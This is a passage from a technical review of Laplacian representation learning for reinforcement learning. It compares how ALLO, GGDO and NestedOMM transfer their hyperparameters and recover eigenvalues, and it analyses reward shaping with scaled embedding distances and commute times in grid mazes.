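Gomez and colleagues' main objection to GGDO is how researchers choose its settings. Earlier work tried several values and kept the one with the highest cosine similarity to the true eigenvectors. This is easy in a small maze, but a researcher who already has the eigenvectors does not need a network to approximate them. In a large environment, the score is unavailable. Researchers also cannot rely on reusing a value tuned in a small maze, because GGDO's best value of b depended on the grid when Gomez and colleagues tested GridRoom-1, GridRoom-16 and GridMaze-19. ALLO's final score depended much less on its initial b.

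The twelve-grid comparison tests this because both methods used settings chosen on those three grids. For GGDO, Gomez and colleagues used the best value of b, 2.0. They started ALLO from the same value and chose its growth rate, 0.01, by performance on the same grids. The averages below separate the three tuning grids from the other nine.

| Method | Three tuning grids | Nine other grids |
|---|---|---|
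| ALLO | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| GGDO | 0.994 | 0.766 |

With a setting chosen for these grids, GGDO is nearly as good as ALLO, but with the same setting it fails on several of the others, as the objection predicts. ALLO's settings transferred well, and its small drop comes entirely from GridRoomSym-4. But Gomez and colleagues chose the growth rate by comparing results with the true eigenvectors. The theorem gives a lower bound for b and no value for the rate, so the phrase "eliminating the hyperparameter dependence" in their abstract is an overstatement. The result shows that one choice worked for eleven coordinates on a dozen related grids.

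Their statement that GGDO is impossible to tune without the solution is also too strong. Anyone can measure the length of a coordinate from sampled states, so the vanished coordinates on GridMaze-7 would have been visible without ground truth. Rotation is harder to detect, but one can test for it with GGDO's own loss. To do this, one can make the learned coordinates orthonormal in order, estimate the weighted sum of their smoothness terms from fresh transitions, and prefer the run with the lowest value. With distinct eigenvalues, only the exact eigenvectors reach the minimum. The test would work best for the failures that change the loss most. On GridRoom-64 the differences would be a few ten-thousandths, so the estimate would need a great deal of data.

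The question is starting to matter in practice because researchers now apply ALLO where no exact eigenvectors are available. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) proposes using ALLO to learn from pixels, and notes that Vijayan and colleagues already build on it in Atari and ProcGen, two collections of video games. A badly chosen growth rate might go unnoticed there, although a collapsed network would be easy to spot.

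### A rerun with a method that has no penalty to tune

Ryu and colleagues tested how well ALLO's settings transfer when they reran the benchmark in 2025. Their own method adapts the orbital minimization method, which computational chemists developed in the 1990s to find the lowest-energy states of electrons. It looks for the largest eigenvalues of a matrix instead of the smallest, so for a symmetric P they work with I + P, which has the same eigenvectors as I − P in reverse order. With the coordinates as the columns of F, the loss is the trace of

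(I − FFᵀ)²(I + P).

A coordinate that points along an eigenvector of I + P with eigenvalue a contributes a(1 − s)² to the loss, where s is the coordinate's squared length. For any positive a, this is lowest at s = 1, so the coordinate does not shrink and the method needs no penalty. If a were negative, the loss would fall without limit as the coordinate grew. The method adds the identity to P to prevent this, because P's eigenvalues can be as low as −1.

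This loss determines only the span, so Ryu and colleagues use the nested losses described earlier to obtain ordered eigenvectors. They call the result NestedOMM. In one version, each coordinate responds only to the coordinates before it, which again requires stop-gradients.

The rerun used position inputs, eleven coordinates and a million transitions per grid, as in the original experiment. Each grid had four NestedOMM runs and ten ALLO runs, the latter with ALLO's recommended settings. The score was the mean cosine, corrected for repeated eigenvalues. The paper concludes that NestedOMM performs "comparably" to ALLO without any tuning. Four runs are enough to detect a large difference in accuracy, but if one run in ten collapses, four runs will show no collapse about two-thirds of the time.

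The lowest scores came from GridMaze-26, GridMaze-32, GridRoom-32 and GridRoom-64, whose eigenvalues are very close together. But ALLO averaged above 0.99 on all four grids in the original experiment, so close eigenvalues do not always lead to low scores.

They then raised the number of coordinates to 50 and the number of transitions to five million. ALLO's old settings no longer worked well, so they retuned it, but they did not retune NestedOMM. They tried four initial values of b with seven growth rates on the three tuning grids Gomez and colleagues had used. The best combination was b = 1 with a growth rate of 0.1, ten times the old rate.

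| Grid, 50 coordinates | ALLO, old settings | ALLO, retuned | NestedOMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridMaze-17 | 0.815 | 0.980 | 0.944 |
| GridMaze-19 | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| GridMaze-26 | 0.436 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| GridMaze-32 | 0.334 | 0.736 | 0.654 |
| GridRoom-1 | 0.808 | 0.909 | 0.953 |

Retuning raised ALLO's average over these five grids from 0.63 to 0.88, while NestedOMM reached 0.87 without retuning. ALLO's old settings, which had transferred from three grids to nine others, did not work as well with more coordinates. Gomez and colleagues' objection to GGDO therefore applies to ALLO too, though less severely. GridMaze-17 is the clearest example, because ALLO had scored 0.999 there with eleven coordinates and the old settings.

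The retuned scores come from three runs per grid and NestedOMM's from five, so the differences between them are less certain than the gain from retuning. NestedOMM removes the need to tune the penalty coefficient and its growth rate, but it still has other settings, such as the learning rate and network size, which Ryu and colleagues kept the same for both methods.

### Scoring by edges instead of eigenvectors

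In October 2026, *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* extended ALLO from a single graph to families of graphs. One network summarises a sample of a graph's edges as a vector. A second uses that vector to produce the Laplacian representation of each node, and a third predicts the dual variables. The trained system can embed unseen graphs without further training.

The evaluation uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC) rather than cosine similarity to exact eigenvectors. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair of nodes lies closer together in the embedding than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On 1,024 new graphs, averaged over three seeds, the AUC was 0.993 for random trees with 10 nodes and 0.953 for trees with 20. For scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links, it was 0.980 and 0.847 at the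 same sizes. A second test tries to recover the edges from the distances and is scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted edges that are real with the share of real edges found. When the test supplied the true number of links at each node, F1 ranged from 0.983 for the 10-node trees to 0.613 for the 20-node scale-free networks.

The corridor's rotated copy has an AUC of 1, because rotation preserves distances and the three neighbouring pairs are closer together than the other three. Replacing the third eigenvector with the fourth lowers the AUC to 0.5. The score therefore doesn't depend on the choice of basis but can detect a wrong span, which suits an application that needs only distances.

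An AUC of 0.847 is harder to interpret as evidence about the learned eigenvectors, because exact eigenvectors could also score below 1. A hub's neighbours can lie at very different distances from it, and the system keeps only 16 coordinates for a graph of 20 nodes. Scoring the exact embedding in the same way would show how much of the shortfall comes from training and how much from the representation. The published results do not include that comparison, although a computer can decompose a matrix of that size almost instantly.

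## Eigenvalue recovery: accurate directions with inaccurate eigenvalues

On GridMaze-7, ALLO's coordinates had a mean absolute cosine of 0.9996 with the exact eigenvectors, yet its estimate of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue was 28 per cent too low. Cosine compares only directions, so this error does not affect it. Accurate eigenvalues matter for methods that use them to scale the coordinates, such as Shehmar and colleagues' planner, which learns both eigenvectors and eigenvalues with ALLO.

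### Two estimators

*Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* trains a network with GGDO and then averages each coordinate's squared change over the recorded transitions:

λᵢ ≈ E[(fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s′))²].

The right constant in front of this average depends on the Laplacian. Gomez and colleagues derive a factor of ½ for I − P. In the corridor, the exact second eigenvector, scaled so that its mean square is 1, has an average squared change of 0.586. This equals its eigenvalue under D − A and is twice its eigenvalue under I − P, 0.293. The formula without the ½ gives the eigenvalue of D − A here only because the corridor has two actions. On a grid with four actions, D − A is four times I − P, so the average squared change over one-step transitions would be half the eigenvalue of D − A. A common factor of ½ is harmless when the eigenvalues only set the relative lengths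 of the coordinates, but it would count as a 50 per cent error in a test of eigenvalue accuracy.

The formula also requires the coordinate to have a mean square of 1. A coordinate at half its correct length has a quarter of the squared change, so its estimate is 75 per cent too low. Dividing by the coordinate's mean square corrects this and gives the Rayleigh quotient, ⟨f, Lf⟩ / ⟨f, f⟩, which does not depend on the coordinate's length.

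ALLO estimates each eigenvalue λ_j from the dual variable β_jj, which converges to −2λ_j, so the estimate is −β_jj/2. The factor of 2 arises because the stop-gradient lets gradients flow through only one of the two copies of f_j in ⟨f_j, f_j⟩, which halves the constraint's gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the dual variable would converge to −λ_j, as Gomez and colleagues show in a separate lemma. *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* describes the dual variables only as proportional to the eigenvalues, omitting the constant needed for a numerical comparison.

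Before equilibrium, the estimate can be too low even if the direction is perfect. Suppose a coordinate points along its eigenvector but has squared length s. Setting ALLO's gradient to zero gives

−β_jj/2 = λ_j − b(1 − s),

where b is the penalty strength. The penalty carries part of the load that the dual variable should carry alone. With b = 2, a squared length of 0.995 lowers the estimate by 0.01, which is a fifth of an eigenvalue of 0.05.

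### What a rotation does to the estimates

Let qᵢ be the cosine of a unit-length coordinate u with eigenvector i. The expansion used earlier for the graph drawing objective then gives

⟨u, Lu⟩ = Σ qᵢ²λᵢ.

The squared cosines add up to 1, so the estimate is a weighted mean of the true eigenvalues. A rotation leaves the sum of the estimates unchanged, because that sum is the graph drawing objective.

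In the corridor's rotated copy, both altered coordinates weight the eigenvalues 0.586 and 2 equally. Both estimates are therefore 1.293, which is 121 per cent above the first eigenvalue and 35 per cent below the second. Under the discounted Laplacian with γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.725 and 0.900 and both estimates are 0.813, so the errors shrink to +12 and −10 per cent although the embedding is the same.

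Small rotations barely affect the eigenvalue estimates. If two eigenvectors mix through an angle θ, each estimate moves by sin²θ times the difference between their eigenvalues. Rotating the corridor's pair by 10 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.985, moves the estimates by 0.04.

Errors in direction also cannot lower every estimate, because the estimates for d orthonormal coordinates add up to at least the sum of the d smallest eigenvalues. If the total is smaller than that, something other than direction must be wrong.

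### The eigenvalues that ALLO and GGDO recovered

Gomez and colleagues compared the two estimators on their twelve grids, averaging over 60 seeds. They report that the mean relative error over the ten eigenvalues after the first was larger for the GGDO-based estimate on every grid, at a significance level of 0.01. Their figure plots the difference between the two methods' relative errors, so it shows that ALLO did better but not how large ALLO's own errors were. The appendix lists the values. The table gives a selection, with relative errors in brackets.

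| Grid | Eigenvalue | True | ALLO | GGDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridRoom-64 | 2nd | 0.0004 | 0.0007 (+75%) | 0.0006 (+50%) |
| GridRoom-16 | 2nd | 0.0016 | 0.0017 (+6%) | 0.0016 (0%) |
| GridRoom-4 | 2nd | 0.0490 | 0.0392 (−20%) | 0.0357 (−27%) |
| GridRoom-1 | 2nd | 0.0895 | 0.0728 (−19%) | 0.0610 (−32%) |
| GridMaze-7 | 2nd | 0.1833 | 0.1325 (−28%) | 0.1034 (−44%) |
| GridRoom-1 | 11th | 0.4622 | 0.4244 (−8%) | 0.0419 (−91%) |
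| GridRoom-4 | 11th | 0.5209 | 0.4802 (−8%) | 0.0000 (−100%) |
| GridMaze-7 | 11th | 0.9091 | 0.8572 (−6%) | 0.0000 (−100%) |

ALLO's mean cosine was above 0.99 on all five of these grids. Across the twelve grids, its estimate was too low for every eigenvalue above 0.0021. Chance cannot explain this, because the GridRoom-4 estimate of 0.0392 varied by only 0.0003 across seeds. The spread of GGDO's estimates is uncertain, since the appendix prints the same standard deviation for both methods in every row, even where GGDO's estimate is 0.0000.

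GGDO came closer than ALLO to some of the smallest eigenvalues, including those in the first two rows of the table, so the statement by Gomez and colleagues that ALLO is more accurate across the whole range is slightly too broad.

### Do the two columns describe the same matrix?

Rotation does not explain ALLO's low eigenvalue estimates. GridMaze-7 has eleven states and the network had eleven outputs, so the estimates for any orthonormal embedding, rotated or not, must add up to the trace of the matrix, which is 7.047, but ALLO's add up to 6.284.

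Symmetrisation can also be ruled out. If GridMaze-7's true eigenvalues come from the discounted Laplacian with γ = 0.9, the corresponding eigenvalues of P sum to 6.00. This is the trace of P for eleven cells joined by ten passages, where 24 of the 44 state-action pairs run into a wall and leave the agent in place. Such a P is symmetric, so every way of symmetrising it gives the same result.

Symmetrisation could matter elsewhere, and Giorgi and colleagues point out that transitions in practical problems are often far from symmetric. The squared change is the same in both directions of a transition, so its average always corresponds to the Laplacian weighted by visit frequency. In the corridor where the agent turns back at the walls, the second eigenvalue is 0.5 for the weighted Laplacian and 0.459 for the unweighted formula. A perfect estimate would therefore look 9 per cent too high if it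 were compared with the unweighted value.

The spacing of the training pairs is a more plausible explanation for the error. Gomez and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues for the training procedure but don't report the spacing or the episode length. Suppose they drew pairs τ steps apart, with τ at least 1 and weights set by γ = 0.9, from episodes of 50 steps, a length both earlier papers used on grids. Long spacings are unavailable near the end of an episode, which reduces the mean spacing from 10 steps to about 7.1. The reference matrix also includes spacings of zero, so its mean spacing is 9. For a slowly varying eigenvector, the multi-step eigenvalue is roughly the mean spacing times the one-step eigenvalue, so the estimate should be about 7.1/9 of the true value, or 21 per cent too low.

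For faster eigenvectors the prediction needs a sum. If r steps remain in the episode and p is the eigenvalue of P, the sampled pairs have the eigenvalue

Σ γ^(τ−1)(1 − p^τ) / Σ γ^(τ−1),

with both sums running from τ = 1 to r, and the result then averages over r from 1 to 49. The next table compares this with the values for GridRoom-1, averaging the estimates for repeated eigenvalues.

| True | Predicted for sampled pairs | ALLO | Predicted for GGDO | GGDO |
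|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0895 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 0.1643 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| 0.2801 | 0.243 | 0.242 | 0.119 | 0.118 |
| 0.3277 | 0.289 | 0.288 | 0.114 | 0.113 |
| 0.4376 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| 0.4622 | 0.427 | 0.424 | 0.044 | 0.043 |

ALLO's estimates are within 1 per cent of the prediction. If the assumption is right, ALLO recovered the eigenvalues of the matrix it was trained on, and the "true" column lists those of a slightly different matrix. Both matrices have the same eigenvectors, so the cosine was unaffected.

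### Lengths that the cosine ignores

GGDO's estimates rise with the true eigenvalue, peak at 0.118 and then fall. The shrinkage under a fixed penalty explains this curve. Without a correction for length, an eigenvalue λ yields an estimate of λ(1 − cλ), where c is a constant. The GGDO predictions above take λ from the second column and use c = 2.1, the only number fitted to the data. The curve reaches zero at a true eigenvalue of about 0.505, close to the cut-off of 0.5 above which GGDO's coordinates vanished.

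GGDO's mean cosine on GridRoom-1 was 0.991, almost the same as ALLO's, but it underestimated the largest eigenvalue by 91 per cent. Dividing each squared change by the coordinate's mean square should have brought GGDO's eigenvalue estimates on this grid close to ALLO's. Much of ALLO's reported advantage may therefore come from an estimator that lacks this division, although the division doesn't work for a coordinate that is zero everywhere.

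The spacing of pairs does not explain all of ALLO's error on GridMaze-7. GridMaze-7 and GridRoom-1 share a true eigenvalue of 0.4622, which ALLO estimated as 0.3645 on GridMaze-7 and about 0.424 on GridRoom-1. GGDO's estimates were nearly equal on the two grids (0.0437 and about 0.043), so both grids probably used the same sampling, and the difference between ALLO's estimates probably came from its dual variables.

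| True, GridMaze-7 | Predicted for sampled pairs | ALLO | ALLO / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1833 | 0.154 | 0.1325 | 0.86 |
| 0.4622 | 0.427 | 0.3645 | 0.85 |
| 0.5208 | 0.492 | 0.4186 | 0.85 |
| 0.7148 | 0.727 | 0.6158 | 0.85 |
| 0.9091 | 1.016 | 0.8572 | 0.84 |

Unfinished training would produce a nearly constant ratio like this one. If the dual variables start at zero and the network adjusts much faster than they do, every estimate approaches its eigenvalue at the same relative rate, which is inversely proportional to the penalty coefficient b. This coefficient grows with the squared constraint errors, and large eigenvalues cause large errors by shortening the coordinates. GridMaze-7 has the largest eigenvalues of the twelve grids, so its b may have grown most and slowed its dual variables most.

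Another explanation is possible for GridMaze-7 alone. If its training pairs included spacings of zero, the predictions would be within about 1 per cent of ALLO's values even if training had finished. But the same assumption would put ALLO's first non-zero estimate on GridRoom-1 at 0.063 instead of 0.073, and would roughly double GGDO's estimate of 0.0437 on GridMaze-7.

The cause is still uncertain because these fits assume an episode length and a sampling rule. Measuring the eigenvalues of the matrix that the sampled pairs actually define, along with the mean square of each coordinate at the end of training, would determine the cause.

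### Relative and absolute error near zero

On GridRoom-64, ALLO's absolute error for the second eigenvalue was 0.0003, a relative error of 75 per cent. On GridMaze-7, its absolute error for the last eigenvalue was much larger, at 0.0519, but its relative error was only 6 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is imprecise. Because the eigenvalues are rounded to four decimals, the relative error could be anywhere from 44 to 114 per cent.

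The weighted-mean formula probably explains the overestimates at the bottom of the range. If a coordinate takes 0.0004 of its squared length from rough functions with eigenvalues near 1, its estimate rises by about 0.0004. For a true eigenvalue of 0.0004, that doubles the estimate, yet the coordinate's cosine with the exact eigenvector would still be a nearly perfect 0.9998.

Relative error is undefined when the true eigenvalue is zero. Gomez and colleagues describe GridMaze-32 as containing totally disconnected regions, and a graph has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected piece. Their appendix lists the grid's second eigenvalue as 0.0000 and ALLO's estimate as 0.0007. The published average leaves out only the first eigenvalue, so on this grid it still divides by zero or by a number very close to it.

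Relative error is also asymmetric. An estimate of zero has an error of 100 per cent, the same as an estimate of twice the true value, while the error of an overestimate has no upper limit. The absolute logarithm of the ratio of estimated to true value treats halving and doubling alike, but it is infinite for a vanished coordinate.

The choice between relative and absolute error should depend on how the eigenvalues will be used. Relative error is the right measure when coordinates are divided by the square root of their eigenvalues, and a percentage error common to all coordinates does no harm. ALLO's errors on GridRoom-64 differ between coordinates, and would make the second 24 per cent too short and the eleventh 7 per cent too long. Absolute error is the better guide for the value-function expansion, where an eigenvector's weight is 1/(1 − γp), which stays finite as the Laplacian eigenvalue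 1 − p approaches zero. With γ = 0.9, changing 1 − p from 0.0004 to 0.0007 lowers the weight by about 0.3 per cent.

### The residual

An eigenvector can be checked without knowing the exact answer. Scale the coordinate u to length one, compute ρ = ⟨u, Lu⟩, and take the length of what is left over:

residual = ‖Lu − ρu‖.

The residual is zero exactly when u is an eigenvector. Its square equals Σ qᵢ²(λᵢ − ρ)², the variance of the eigenvalues whose eigenvectors u mixes. For a symmetric L, the distance from ρ to the nearest true eigenvalue is at most the residual.

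ALLO's equilibrium condition requires the residual to be zero, with −β_jj/2 in place of ρ. For testing, ρ is the better choice because with any other number μ, the squared length of Lu − μu is the squared residual plus (ρ − μ)², so an error in the eigenvalue would look like an error in the direction.

The table scores the corridor under D − A, leaving out the constant function. Its eigenvalue estimates do not correct for length.

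| Other two coordinates | Estimates | Relative errors | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 2nd and 3rd | 0.586, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The same, 3rd at half length | 0.586, 0.5 | 0, −75% | 0, 0 |
| The same two, swapped | 2, 0.586 | +241%, −71% | 0, 0 |
| Rotated copy | 1.293, 1.293 | +121%, −35% | 0.707, 0.707 |
| 2nd and 4th | 0.586, 3.414 | 0, +71% | 0, 0 |

The residual detects the rotation but not the swap or the missing third eigenvector, because it tests only whether a coordinate is an eigenvector, not which eigenvector it is. Sorting the values of ρ would expose the swap. A missing eigenvector is harder to notice without the true eigenvalues, although a second training run with a smaller sum of ρ would reveal it.

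For a small rotation by θ, the residual is sin θ cos θ times the difference between the eigenvalues, while the eigenvalue error is sin²θ times that difference. The residual is the more sensitive test because it is almost six times as large at 10 degrees. It also needs no correction for repeated eigenvalues, since every basis of their plane has a residual of zero. However, the residual can also be very small when eigenvalues are nearly equal. Rotating the second and third eigenvectors of GridRoom-64 by 45 degrees gives a residual of only 0.0003, so the residual is hard to interpret without comparing it with the distance to the neighbouring eigenvalues.

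Computing the residual requires Lu, which depends on the expected value of u after one step from each state. In a small grid with known rules, a program can compute this expectation by averaging over the four actions, without an eigendecomposition. Recorded data usually contain only one next state per visit, and using the value of u there instead of the expectation adds the variance of the next value to the squared residual. In the corridor under I − P, with u scaled to a mean square of 1, the exact second eigenvector would then have an average squared residual of 0.5 instead of zero. Multiplying the errors from two independent next states with the same starting state removes this bias, but drawing both requires a simulator that can return to a chosen state.

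When P is symmetric, ordinary trajectories are enough. For the same scaling,

residual² = E[u(s₀)u(s₂)] − (E[u(s₀)u(s₁)])²,

where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are successive states. For each altered coordinate of the rotated copy, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.125, so the residual is 0.354, half its value under D − A, as it should be. The test works even if training used the discounted Laplacian, which has the same eigenvectors. In a large environment, however, the result is a small difference between two noisy averages, and for the smoothest eigenvectors both averages are close to 1.

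## Reaching a goal in a maze: reward shaping with embedding distances

A practical way to test an embedding without exact eigenvectors is to use it to guide an agent towards a goal and measure how fast the agent learns. Wu and colleagues introduced this test alongside the GDO gap in 2018, and two later papers repeated it with other embeddings. Unlike cosine similarity, the test is sensitive to the relative lengths of the coordinates and unaffected by rotation, the difference that cosine similarity penalises most.

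### The reward and the 2018 experiments

An agent that has to reach one cell of a maze often gets a sparse reward, which is 0 for arriving at the goal and −1 for every other step. Until the agent first stumbles on the goal, all actions look equally bad. Reward shaping adds a signal of progress. For a step that ends in state s′, with goal g and embedding φ, the usual mixture is

r = ½ · (sparse reward) − ½ · |φ(s′) − φ(g)|.

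The experimenter then plots success against the number of steps the agent has taken and compares these learning curves for different rewards.

Wu and colleagues weighted the distance reward and the sparse reward equally because the distance alone gave too weak a signal near the goal. A smooth embedding places neighbouring cells close together, so the distance reward is almost as high beside the goal as on it. The sparse reward adds a clear difference between the two.

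In their grid experiment, Wu and colleagues used three 15-by-15 mazes called OneRoom, TwoRooms and HardMaze. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action, with five random seeds. The embedding had 20 coordinates and was trained with GDO on the transitions of a random policy. They compared it with the sparse reward alone, the straight-line distance to the goal, and an equal mixture of those two. In OneRoom, every shaped reward clearly beat the sparse one. In the other two mazes, where walls make the straight-line distance misleading, the DQN learned fastest with the embedding mixture.

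The experiments also used two simulated bodies in three-dimensional mazes, PointMass, with 6 state variables, and Ant, a walking robot with 29. The agents learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm similar to DQN that handles continuous actions. A goal specifies only a position, while a state also includes quantities such as velocity, so the goal has no single embedding. One version of the test embedded only positions, and the other embedded full states and used an arbitrary state at the goal position as the target. Both versions outperformed the other rewards, although the first ignores velocity and the second steers the agent towards one particular state at the goal position.

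A setting in the appendix meant that these embeddings were not plain eigenvectors. To control the size of the distances, Wu and colleagues trained each coordinate on the grids towards a mean square of 0.05 instead of 1. With 20 coordinates, one of them constant, two random states would then be about √1.9, or 1.4, apart, which is comparable to the sparse penalty of 1. But a smaller target also strengthens the shrinkage described earlier for GDO. With their penalty weight of 5, the loss is lowest when an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has a mean square of 0.05(1 − 2λ), which falls to zero at λ = 0.5 and stays there for larger λ. In an open 15-by-15 room, only about ten of the 20 eigenvectors would remain in the embedding. If training came close to this minimum, the distances gave more weight to the smooth eigenvectors, which turned out to matter later.

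### Why a rotation cannot change the result

Suppose a rotation matrix Q turns each embedding φ(s), written as a row, into φ(s)Q. Let Δ = φ(s) − φ(g). The squared distance after the rotation is

|ΔQ|² = ΔQQᵀΔᵀ = ΔΔᵀ = |Δ|²,

because QQᵀ is the identity. Every distance is the same as before, and so is every reward. In the grid experiments the agent's own network receives the agent's position rather than the embedding, so the embedding can influence learning only through the reward. Two agents with the same random seed, one shaped by the exact eigenvectors and the other by a rotated copy, would take the same actions throughout training.

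A learning curve based on all coordinates therefore cannot distinguish a perfectly trained GDO embedding from a perfectly trained GGDO one, even though the mean absolute cosine on GridRoom was 0.24 for GDO and 0.99 for GGDO. This holds despite shrinkage, because with the same penalty weight both losses shorten each eigenvector by the same factor at their minimum, so the two embeddings still differ only by a rotation.

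Wang and colleagues ran this comparison in 2021 on GridRoom and GridMaze. They trained DQN for 200,000 steps, in episodes of 150 steps, and averaged the success rate over several goals. They plot all-coordinate curves for both losses, but give no numbers and claim no difference. Their introduction states that the new embedding accelerates learning more than the old one, but the evidence they describe is that one low coordinate of the GGDO embedding significantly outperformed the alternatives, including all the coordinates together. Their results therefore don't contradict the prediction. If two all-coordinate curves did differ by more than chance, the likely causes would be errors in the span or in the lengths of the coordinates, since rotation can be ruled out.

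### One coordinate at a time

The single-coordinate test does depend on rotation. Wang and colleagues replaced the distance with the squared difference in coordinate i alone, (fᵢ(s′) − fᵢ(g))², and trained a separate agent for each coordinate after the constant one. Agents learned fastest with the low coordinates.

The corridor shows why, with the goal at state 1. The table gives the squared difference between each state and the goal.

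| Coordinate | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 2nd | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.71 |
| Exact 3rd | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rotated copy, 2nd | 0.96 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| Rotated copy, 3rd | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The second eigenvector ranks the states correctly. The third has the same value at both ends of the corridor, so the shaping half of the reward would be the same at the far end as at the goal. Higher eigenvectors oscillate more and create more false goals like this. Both coordinates of the rotated copy also rank the states wrongly. Its second coordinate makes the far end look closer to the goal than the neighboring cell does, and its third makes state 3 almost indistinguishable from the goal. Yet in every column, the two exact rows have the same sum as the two rotated rows, which is the squared distance over both coordinates.

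This experiment supports the cosine as a score for anyone who plans to use a single coordinate. It is weaker evidence that one coordinate is better than ten, because the single-coordinate reward is a squared difference, while the all-coordinate reward is an ordinary distance. Squaring reduces the signal near the goal and increases it far away, which changes the weight of the distance reward relative to the sparse reward. A fair comparison would square both or neither.

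### Exact eigenvectors that rank states wrongly

Both earlier papers assumed that states close together in the embedding are easy to reach from one another. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* found that this is often false, even for the exact eigenvectors. In four of its five example mazes, a state A is nearer to the goal than a state B, but A's embedding is farther from the goal's embedding than B's is. As an agent walked from B through A to the goal, its reward would fall and then rise.

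The first section showed the same fault in the corridor. The squared distances from state 1 to states 2, 3 and 4, computed over the second and third eigenvectors, are 1.15, 1.85 and 1.71.

An unscaled embedding is informative about distance only because it omits most of the eigenvectors, so adding more does not fix this. If the embedding includes all of them, the matrix with one row per state is orthogonal, so its rows are perpendicular unit vectors and every pair of states is exactly √2 apart. In the corridor, adding the missing fourth eigenvector would raise all three squared distances to 2. The full set of eigenvectors is a rotated one-hot encoding, and Wu and colleagues point out that a distance between one-hot encodings is equivalent to a sparse reward.

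*Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* corrects this by dividing each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives the smooth eigenvectors more weight. For the corridor with L = D − A, scaling with the eigenvalues 0.586 and 2 changes the squared distances to 0.75, 1.96 and 2.91, which are in the right order.

### How the scaling produces commute times

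With all non-constant eigenvectors included, the scaled squared distance is proportional to the round-trip commute time. This takes only a few steps to prove.

Let h_t(x) be the expected number of steps from x to t. For any x other than t, it equals 1 plus the average of h_t over the neighbours of x. Multiplying by the number of neighbours, deg(x), and rearranging gives

(Lh_t)(x) = deg(x).

The entries of Lh_t must add up to zero, because each column of L does. At t itself the entry is therefore deg(t) − V, where V is the sum of all degrees. The same holds for the walk to s. Subtracting the two equations cancels the degrees and leaves

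L(h_t − h_s) = V at s, −V at t, and 0 elsewhere.

Expanding in eigenvectors turns multiplication by L into multiplication by λᵢ, so, up to a constant function,

h_t − h_s = V Σ (eᵢ(s) − eᵢ(t)) eᵢ / λᵢ.

Now take the value of each side at s minus its value at t. Since h_t(t) and h_s(s) are both zero, the left side becomes h_t(s) + h_s(t), the commute time, and the result is

commute time = V Σ (eᵢ(s) − eᵢ(t))² / λᵢ.

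The sums run over the non-constant eigenvectors of a connected graph. In the corridor, the fourth eigenvector adds 0.25, 0.04 and 0.09 to the three squared distances, which brings them to exactly 1, 2 and 3. If the agent always turns back at the walls, V is 6 and the commute times are 6, 12 and 18 steps. If it sometimes stays in place at a wall, each wall counts as an extra link from the end state to itself, V is 8, and the times are 8, 16 and 24 steps. The factor V does not affect the ranking.

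An embedding with d coordinates omits part of this sum. Over the omitted eigenvectors, the squared differences between two states add up to at most 2, and each is divided by at least the first omitted eigenvalue λ, so the omitted part is at most 2/λ. Shehmar and colleagues give a bound of the same order.

Leaving terms out of the commute time can also be an advantage. On large graphs, the exact commute time tends to depend only on how many neighbours the two end states have, not on where they are. This effect comes mainly from the rough eigenvectors, so an embedding that leaves them out keeps the large-scale layout that the full commute time loses. Adding coordinates can therefore bring the distance closer to the commute time while making it a worse guide to the goal.

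In practice the scaling is also weaker than the formula suggests. Training commonly uses pairs of states several steps apart, with weights set by γ, and the learned eigenvalues then belong to the multi-step Laplacian. Suppose the transition matrix P is symmetric and μ is an eigenvalue of I − P. For pairs at least one step apart, the corresponding multi-step eigenvalue is μ / (1 − γ + γμ), and its inverse is

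(1 − γ)/μ + γ.

The scaled squared distance is therefore a weighted average of the squared commute-time distance, with weight 1 − γ, and the original unscaled squared distance, with weight γ. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the result is 1.18, 2.06 and 2.12, so the far end is correctly the farthest, but by only 0.06. The problem is smaller in large mazes. For an eigenvector with μ = 0.001, the commute-time term is 100 and the unscaled term is 0.9, so the commute time dominates.

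### Fewer than half the steps

The 2022 experiments used two grids, with 391 and 611 states, and two continuous mazes in which the agent steers a ball. The eigenvectors came from GGDO, and the eigenvalues came from their average squared change along transitions. The agents learned with DQN on the grids and DDPG in the continuous mazes, using the same half-and-half reward as before. Each result is an average over several goals, with ten runs per goal.

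Along example paths to the goal, the unscaled distance rose on some stretches, while the scaled distance fell all the way. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* reports learning curves in which scaling also beat the unscaled embedding, the straight-line distance and the sparse reward by a wide margin in all four mazes. It reached the same performance as the unscaled embedding in fewer than half the steps. Shaping also improved substantially when the embedding came from pictures of the grid instead of positions.

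The experimenters also shaped rewards with the exact eigenvectors. The exact unscaled embedding performed about as well as the learned unscaled one, so approximation error had not held the learned embedding back. The exact unscaled embedding has perfect scores on the metrics in the earlier sections, with a GDO gap of zero, a mean absolute cosine of 1 and no subspace error, but it still performed clearly worse than another embedding with the same scores.

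The learned scaled embedding also matched the exact scaled one. GGDO's eigenvalue estimates can be far too low, but here the errors cancel. If the penalty halves a coordinate's length, the average squared change falls to a quarter and its square root to a half, so dividing the coordinate by this root restores the correct length. A test of eigenvalue accuracy would require correcting the estimate for length, but that correction would leave the scaled coordinate too short unless the experimenter also normalised the coordinate itself.

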